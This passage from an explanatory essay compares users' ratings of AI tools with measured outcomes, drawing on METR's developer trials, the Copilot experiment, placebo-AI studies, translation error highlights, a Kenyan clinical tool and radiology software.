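One of the four intervals just includes zero. METR's own interval for the same 18.8% runs from 1.6% to 39%, but Lijo used a method that allows for more uncertainty when a trial has only 16 people. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore not overwhelming, but there is stronger evidence that they overestimated its benefit, because none of the intervals comes near a 20% saving.

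AI may still have helped with many individual tasks. Each task was done only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A developer who remembers AI saving an hour on one task may be right about that task and still be wrong about the average.

### Newer tools and a trial that developers avoided

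In August 2025, METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust its results. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero.

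METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers now had several AI agents working at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

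Held-back tasks can hide a real saving. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for three tasks and make no difference to the other seven, so it would save 1.5 hours out of 10, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving. Enthusiasm for AI led people to overestimate its effect in the first trial and made the effect harder to measure in the second.

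Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and comparing different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This difference shows how quickly a result about particular tools can go out of date, although the pilot did not measure how long the task would take without AI.

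Other evidence from 2026 points to large gains. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyse the test results. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

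### A reported threefold speed gain

People now report much larger time savings than in early 2025. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which means taking two thirds less time. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

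A speedup can overstate the value gained because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The work was ten times as fast, but if the chart was not worth ten hours, the researcher would not have made it without AI. The gain is therefore a moderately useful chart rather than nine saved hours.

The survey had no measured times to compare with the answers, so it cannot show how accurate the answers were. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions.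 It could see the finished work of only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

Even an accurate estimate of one's own time leaves out some of AI's drawbacks. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, covered only the time people said their own tools had saved or lost them, so it missed the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Reported time savings were also a poor guide to mental effort. Among the technical staff who used AI agents, 31% said the agents made their work more mentally demanding and 51% said less, but these answers had almost no correlation (0.11) with the hours they reported saving.

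Time saved by one person can also create work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents made coding more productive but raised output by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and more often led to revisions. Developers could be right that they write code much faster, even if their company releases new software only slightly faster.

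### The Copilot trial and the opposite error

Developers seem to have underestimated how much AI helped them in a 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which 95 freelance programmers were asked to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, with higher pay for faster work. Access to Copilot was assigned at random. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%.

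Afterwards, the programmers with Copilot estimated how much faster it had made them, and their average answer was 35%. Peng and colleagues describe this as a 35% increase in productivity and compare it with the 55.8% reduction in time, but these are different quantities. Someone who does 35% more work per hour needs only 26% less time for the same task, while a 55.8% reduction in time means that programmers with Copilot worked more than twice as fast as those without it. The estimate was therefore too low if it meant a reduction in time, and much too low if it meant an increase in productivity.

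The underestimate is uncertain, however. Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, and the 95% interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the data are compatible with a true saving of 35%. METR's first trial, by contrast, clearly contradicts the 20% saving that its developers reported.

The programmers who had not used Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average estimate was 35%, the same as that of the programmers who had used it for over an hour. Experience did affect the monthly price they said they would pay, which was $27.25 among those who had used Copilot and $16.91 among those who had not.

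Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the two trials' different results to the type of task. Developers in one trial wrote a simple, self-contained web server, which required no knowledge of existing code, while METR's developers changed large programs they knew well. The developers' estimates differed much less than the results did. METR's developers estimated that AI reduced their time by 20%, but it increased their time by 19%. The web server group estimated a 35% reduction, and the measured reduction was 56%. Two small trials cannot establish a pattern, but these results would make sense if people based their estimates partly on a general idea of how much AI helps.

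### Experiments with an AI that did not exist

If general ideas about AI affect people's estimates, they should affect them even when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this with word puzzles in which people unscrambled letters. They told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty to help them do their best, but nothing adjusted the puzzles.

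The analysis of the first experiment covered 255 people in three groups. The first group expected no help. The second believed the puzzles would become easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The third believed an AI was reading their stress levels through a webcam. The second group predicted better performance than the first did, and also rated its performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. All three groups solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 68% and 71%.

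In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI. They expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without, but solved about 24 (61%) in each condition. Even after finishing, they rated their performance higher with the AI. They had predicted their AI score accurately, so the apparent benefit came from underestimating how well they would do alone.

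Telling people that the AI is bad does not necessarily remove this optimism. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify which of two letters had flashed on a screen. Participants wore electrodes and believed that, for half of the experiment, an AI was using their stress levels to adjust the pace. The researchers told about half of them that the system had improved other people's performance, and told the rest that it had worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and the description made no clear difference.

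In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but still expected to be faster and to perform better overall.

This time, believing the AI was active may also have improved performance slightly. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought the AI was active and 611 when they thought it was off, and they were correct in 90.1% and 89.4% of cases, respectively. The speed difference of about 1% is far too small to explain the savings developers report, but it means that a small part of even a measured effect can come from the user's expectations.

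These experiments do not apply directly to error warnings. People can inspect almost nothing about an AI that supposedly adjusts a puzzle's difficulty, but translators can see when a highlighted phrase is correct. Seeing the AI's mistakes may lower high expectations, which could be one reason translators rated plain highlights so poorly. Expectation probably has more influence on questions that users cannot check, such as how long the same text would have taken without help. Six of the eight translators in Leiden believed suggestions had made them faster, but the timings showed no such gain.

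### Judging one's own work with AI

People seem to misjudge how long a task takes with AI more than how long it takes without it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied short everyday tasks, such as simple arithmetic or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
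|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided times about right, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. Just writing the request took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than the predicted time for the whole task. People may think mainly of how fast the chatbot answers and forget the time it takes to write the request and read the reply. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working without it.

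Practice did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two without, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. The AI group was also less likely to agree that the easy tasks would be faster without AI. The session was too short to show what people learn over months of use.

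Even months of use may not make people's estimates of their own speed accurate. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft notes from their conversations with patients. About 87% thought they now spent less time on notes, but computer records showed that they were no more likely to have saved time than the physicians who perceived no saving. Heavier use of the software was associated with a modest reduction in time, so the physicians were not wrong that it could help.

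AI can distort people's judgement of quality as well as time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they still rated themselves about 4 points too high. The people who do worst usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared with AI.

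AI tools can reduce people's overconfidence but sometimes make their self-assessments less precise, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems judge their own abilities. A group's average estimate can then be closer to the truth while individual estimates become less informative.

People may also mistake what they can do with AI for what they can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment in which students practised with unrestricted access to an AI model and then did worse in an exam without it. The students did not recognise that they had done worse.

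## Why ratings and results come apart

Users misjudged the help they received in most of the seven cases, but not always in the same direction.

| Who used the tool, and what it flagged | What users said | What researchers measured | Opinion compared with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight translators in Leiden: doubtful wording, with or without suggestions | Six felt faster with suggestions; five said plain highlights made no difference | No clear change in speed or quality; more planted errors fixed with highlights | Too high for suggestions, too low for highlights |
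| 24 translators in *QE4PE*: doubtful wording, some of it marked by people | 14 of the 18 with highlights said they caught nothing extra | No consistent time saving; more planted errors corrected | Too low |
| 30 programmers: doubtful words in AI-written code | Edit-based highlights more useful than improbability highlights | Faster with edit-based highlights | About right |
| 29 code reviewers: problems in small programs | Kept most of GPT-4's comments; hardly more confident | No more planted issues found, no time saved | Acceptance too high, confidence about right |
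| Clinical officers in Kenya: mistakes in patients' notes | All 36 who answered said care had improved | Better records, no clear change in recovery | Right about records, unproven for patients |
| American radiologists: suspicious spots on mammograms | 55% said the software improved detection, 6% disagreed | No measurable gain in detection | Too high |
| 16 software developers: AI coding tools in general | Felt 20% faster | About 19% slower | Too high |

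Translators underrated the highlights, so a general fondness for AI cannot explain this pattern. People mostly overrated tools that gave them something ready to use, such as replacement wording or finished code. The marks on mammograms are an exception, because they only show where a problem may be, as highlights do, yet many radiologists still believed they helped.

### Errors people would have found anyway

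A user who sees eight correct warnings may credit the tool with finding eight errors, although the reader in the worked example would have found most of them alone. The experiments confirm that people often don't need help with the things a tool marks. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers changed about 65% of the words marked by edit-based highlights, while programmers who saw no highlights changed about 47% of the same words. So roughly seven in ten of those changes would probably have happened anyway. In *QE4PE*, the near-ideal highlights covered 15% of the Italian text, but 55% of the text that translators changed without seeing any highlights.

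However, neither group overrated the tool. The programmers' average rating was just below neutral, and most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them catch any extra errors. A translator reading every sentence closely may notice an error and its highlight together, and so not credit the highlight with finding it.

Radiologists are supposed to read the mammogram before they see the software's marks, so they should also know which cancers they found only because of the marks. They would give the software too much credit only if they skipped or hurried that first reading. The explanation fits the Kenyan clinical officers better. AI Consult checks each part of the record as soon as the officer moves on, so the officer never learns whether they would have noticed the problem themselves a few minutes later.

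### Memorable catches and scattered costs

People easily remember a warning that caught a serious problem, but the time they spend checking warnings is spread over many small moments. Reviewers who received the complete list of issues from Tufano and colleagues spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own. Their reviews listed about ten issues, so the extra time came to about half a minute per issue, which reviewers are unlikely to remember. In one mammography study, the software added 23 seconds per case, but a radiologist may remember a cancer found with its help for years.

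Translators, by contrast, complained about needless highlights and overlooked the one or two serious errors that the highlights had probably helped them fix. A translator corrects a wrong number in an abstract in seconds and doesn't meet anyone affected by it, whereas the officer in Nairobi met the baby with the heart defect and sent the baby to a specialist. Remembering a catch therefore probably raises a user's opinion of a tool mainly when catches are rare and serious and the user learns how the case turned out.

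### Attention drawn to the marked places

If people look mainly where the tool points, they may miss errors elsewhere. This can cancel out the tool's benefit without lowering anyone's opinion of it, because people do not know about the errors they miss. The clearest evidence comes from the code reviewers, who together commented on fewer different lines when they started from GPT-4's review. Radiologists in the Italian test also suspected far fewer of the unmarked cancers when they had the software.

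The evidence from the programmers disappears when the same kinds of words are compared. Programmers with edit-based highlights left 87.1% of the unmarked words unchanged, while those without highlights left 79.3% of all words unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the second figure includes the faulty words that highlights would have marked. The published averages imply that these were about 23% of all words. Programmers without highlights left 53.5% of them unchanged, so they must have left about 87% of the remaining words unchanged, the same as the programmers with highlights. This calculation is rough because the mix of exercises differed slightly between conditions.

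The Italian translators with near-ideal highlights edited more outside the highlights than translators who had none. A warning can also alert people to similar problems. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

Officers who wait for alerts may ask fewer questions of their own, and one result from Kenya might be a sign of this. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, officers with AI Consult classified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it (p = 0.023). But the researchers made nine comparisons of this sort, and if the tool had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 37%.

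### Fluent suggestions and high expectations

Suggested corrections can appeal to users because they look like work already done. The best test of this appeal comes from the translators in Leiden, who saw xTower's highlights both with and without suggested wording. They rated the suggestions as more useful, but they fixed no more planted errors with them and worked no faster. Good prose and length can mislead researchers too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving the skill that the score should measure. When reviewers started from GPT-4's comments, their code reviews were much longer, but they found no more of the planted issues.

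However, fluent suggestions do not always impress people. The programmers who used HiLDe saw alternatives with explanations and left fewer security flaws in their code, but rated the alternatives no more helpful than an ordinary assistant's. The translators in Leiden may also have liked suggestions for good reasons, such as finding the work more pleasant.

The experiments with a nonexistent AI show that merely believing an AI is helping can raise people's ratings of their own performance. The developers in METR's study are probably a real-world example, since months of slower work hardly changed their estimate of how much time AI saved them.

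But expectations cannot explain why the same people rate two similar tools differently. The programmers had no reason to expect more from one kind of highlight than the other, yet they preferred the one that worked better. In translation, too, high expectations did not lead to good ratings for the plain highlights.

### Little room for improvement

A tool can do little to improve work that is already nearly perfect. In *QE4PE*, a machine translation that scores 85 out of 100 can gain at most 15 points from editing. At most levels of starting quality, edited sentences came close to the largest possible gain whether or not translators had highlights, so the highlights had little room to raise scores further.

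The translations still had plenty of room for improvement. Translators without highlights corrected only 44% of the planted errors, and the Italian ones left 98 errors in sentences that had started with 150. The measure therefore limited how much improvement could be detected, because it hardly registered the remaining errors. Code reviewers without the complete list also had room to improve, since they found every planted issue in only 12 of 48 reviews. In Kenya, the measure was again partly the limit, because treatment failure was rare even though treatment errors were common.

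### Studies too small to see a gain

Sometimes users may be right, but the study is too small to confirm it. Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure. A trial of that size could detect a fall from 2% to about 1.8%, by a standard calculation that ignores differences between clinics. The actual trial had fewer than 10,000 patients, and its results are compatible with the officers' belief that they gave better care. The Leiden translators' belief that suggestions saved them a little time is also compatible with the results of their study.

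Small sample sizes do not explain why the studies of developers and radiologists found no benefit. METR's trial had only 16 developers, but its results are clearly incompatible with a 20% time saving. The study by Lehman and colleagues covered more than 600,000 mammograms, and its results are compatible with at most a very small improvement in the share of cancers caught.

A small study or an insensitive measure can hide a real benefit, and narrowed attention can remove one, but none of these explains why people like a tool. Fluent suggestions, memorable catches and high expectations can raise people's opinions of a tool without changing their work. In Leiden, the appeal of a ready-made phrase and the small sample are enough to explain the gap between opinion and measured speed. For the developers, the most likely explanation is a combination of high expectations and time lost checking the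 AI's work. For the radiologists, it is that they remembered a few cancers the tool had marked and missed others it had not. It seems plausible in every case that users credited the tool with errors they would have found anyway, but where researchers could compare the same passages with and without highlights, users did not do this.

### Why people deny help they received

Translators could easily overlook the gain from highlights, and *QE4PE* adds that this gain may matter less to them than the extra mental effort of dealing with highlighted text, which they felt throughout the task.

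The editing software may have made the imbalance worse. In *QE4PE*, a highlight disappeared as soon as the translator edited the word, but a false highlight stayed on the screen unless the translator pressed a button to clear the highlights from the sentence. By the end of a document, most of the useful highlights were gone and many of the useless ones were still visible. The researchers did not test whether this affected opinions, but a study could easily do so by listing the corrected errors at the end.

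An error can also seem obvious once someone has pointed it out. The questionnaire asked translators whether highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so they had to imagine reading a sentence without the highlight they had already seen. Professionals may also be reluctant to say that they would have missed a reversed number or a lost "not". The study doesn't directly support either explanation, and both would apply less to the Kenyan officers, who had less training than doctors and often no senior colleague to ask.

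Some translators who said the highlights made no difference may be right. Only six people worked in each condition across the two languages, so the translators with highlights may have been more careful to begin with. Even if the highlights helped on average, they probably didn't help some translators, such as any who would have caught all the planted errors without them.

### Preference and performance in other research

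*Measuring Usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) collected 113 comparisons, from 57 studies, of people's opinions of software with their performance using it. On average, people liked the systems they used well, but in about a quarter of the comparisons they did not prefer the system they used more efficiently.

*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) found weak correlations between user satisfaction and performance in the raw data of 73 studies. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.196 with efficiency measures such as time, and 0.164 with effectiveness measures such as errors. Squaring these figures shows that satisfaction accounted for about 4% of the variation in efficiency and 3% of the variation in effectiveness.

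The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Nielsen and Levy compared averages for whole systems, and averaging partly cancels out differences between individual users. Raw data contain all those differences, such as one person's habit of giving high marks. The average rating from 50 users may therefore help a developer choose between two designs, even if a single user's rating is almost no guide to how well that user worked. The correlation between time and errors was also only 0.247, so those measures are poor substitutes for each other too.

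These reviews cover ordinary software, whose users can often see whether a task has succeeded. AI advice is harder to judge because it can be wrong and still look convincing. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to make decisions about the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that explained its advice. Participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided, and neither did their performance on an easier substitute task, in which they guessed what the AI would say.

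Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) then tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people chose which ingredients to replace to make a meal healthier. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or click to see it. These obstacles reduced overreliance, meaning people followed wrong advice less often, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

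A developer who chose among these designs by their ratings would therefore have chosen badly. Tufano and colleagues advise code reviewers to finish their own review before they read the AI's. This closely resembles the design in which people had to choose first, so reviewers might dislike it even if it helped them find more bugs. However, the participants who rated the designs worked on an unfamiliar online task, and professionals who understand why they have to wait may object less.

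### Reported and observed gains from AI coding tools

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants and compares what developers report with what researchers observe. It collects 167 results from the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity and classifies each result by its direction.

| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
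|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions (90 results) | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Objective measures (77 results) | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

In the review, developers' perceptions were more often positive than objective measures, which were about twice as likely to be negative. But more than half of the objective results were also positive, which is consistent with many developers' reports that AI helps them. Because the review compares different studies of different tools, it cannot show how often the same developer felt faster but was slower, as in METR's trial.

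Some of the gap comes from how the reviewers classified results, which can make it easier for perceptions to count as positive than for timings. When a study reported a statistical test, the reviewers classified the result by its significance, so a real time saving in a small study could count as neutral. When a study reported shares of answers, they used the most common answer without any test, so a survey in which 50% of developers reported a gain, 40% no change and 10% a loss would count as positive.

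Question wording can have a similar effect. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking developers whether they agree that AI has improved their productivity. A developer who disagrees may have noticed no change or may have become slower, and researchers can't tell which from the answer. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster" would distinguish the two.

The review also found that developers can report gains from a tool they do not trust. Five of the eight results about the AI's quality were negative, mostly complaints about inaccurate output, while most results about time were positive. Eight results are few, but the contrast resembles METR's trial, in which developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and still believed that it saved time. A user who complains about false warnings may therefore still misjudge how much time the tool saves.

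### The case for user ratings

The best argument for ratings is that they can reflect benefits other than faster work and fewer errors. A tool may leave output unchanged but make the day less tiring, give people more confidence in their decisions, or make them feel that someone is looking out for them. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer in Nairobi, works on a team that sees up to six patients an hour and often has no specialist to consult. She told NPR that using the tool was "like having a superior" who comments on the work, a benefit that the trial's main outcome could not measure.

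Studies of output rarely measure well-being. Wittig and colleagues found no measures of it in the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity. Only three papers in the whole review measured it, all by asking developers about problems such as stress and fatigue. There is often no better method, because people are the best judges of whether they feel tired or frustrated. An employer might reasonably pay for a tool that makes a hard job more bearable, even if it saves no time.

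Ratings may also predict whether people will use a tool, which matters because even accurate error highlights can't help a translator who has switched them off. Looi (2026), in *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 147 developers and found that those who reported larger time savings were more likely to say they would use AI more in future (the correlation was 0.23 for writing code and 0.32 for testing it).

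These links are weak, partly because most people gave the same answer. The median developer rated their intention to use AI more for coding 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation to predict. The survey also recorded intentions, not later use, and Looi recruited people by email and through social media contacts, so they may not be typical.

Opinions of quality were an even poorer guide to results. Looi divided the developers into three groups, partly by their ratings of code quality and their plans to use AI.

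| Group | Rated effect on code quality (1–5) | Intention to use AI more (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts (56 people) | 4.69 | 4.49 |
| Pragmatists (53) | 3.40 | 4.51 |
| Cautious (38) | 3.66 | 2.87 |

Convenience and payment can matter more to adoption than how highly people rate a tool. The pragmatists had the lowest opinion of AI's effect on quality but were as keen as the enthusiasts to use more of it. When Looi considered several factors together, people who found AI easy to fit into their work were more inclined to use it, and the quality rating made no significant difference. Radiologists also used computer-aided detection far more than double reading, even though they rated double reading more highly.

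### Effort, confidence and safety

People cannot reliably judge how much work a tool saved them from how hard the task felt. Hornbæk and Law found that people's perceptions, such as how long they thought a task took, generally did not correlate with objective measures of the same thing. Several translators in Leiden praised the suggestions for reducing effort, but the number of keystrokes did not differ significantly between conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the reverse among programmers, who used an average of 210 keystrokes with edit-based highlights and 280 without highlights, but whose workload ratings did not differ significantly. Those ratings depended more on whether the programmers had finished in time. Typing is only part of the effort, so the translators may still have been right that choosing words felt easier.

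Confidence is a benefit if it makes people surer of good decisions than of bad ones. In the code review experiment, even a complete list of issues hardly raised confidence, which seems to have depended more on the reviewer than on the review. More experienced programmers were significantly more confident, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for every ten years of experience, but they were no more likely to find a planted issue. So a tool that raised everyone's confidence would not necessarily have improved their reviews.

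A sense of safety is valuable to a clinician who works alone, and the Kenyan trial found no sign that it harmed patients. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. But the clinicians' reassurance did not noticeably raise patients' satisfaction. Among the 826 patients who answered a survey, the median score was 4 out of 5 both with and without AI Consult, and the odds of high satisfaction were almost identical. A clinician's sense of safety can also be false, as when the model misses a mistake that the clinician has missed too.

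Less effort can be a warning sign. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs people liked least were those that made them stop and think, but these designs also led them to follow less bad advice. If a translator or radiologist finds the work easier with an AI tool, the tool may have removed needless labour, or the person may be checking less carefully. The two can feel the same to the user, so the only way to distinguish them is to count the remaining errors.
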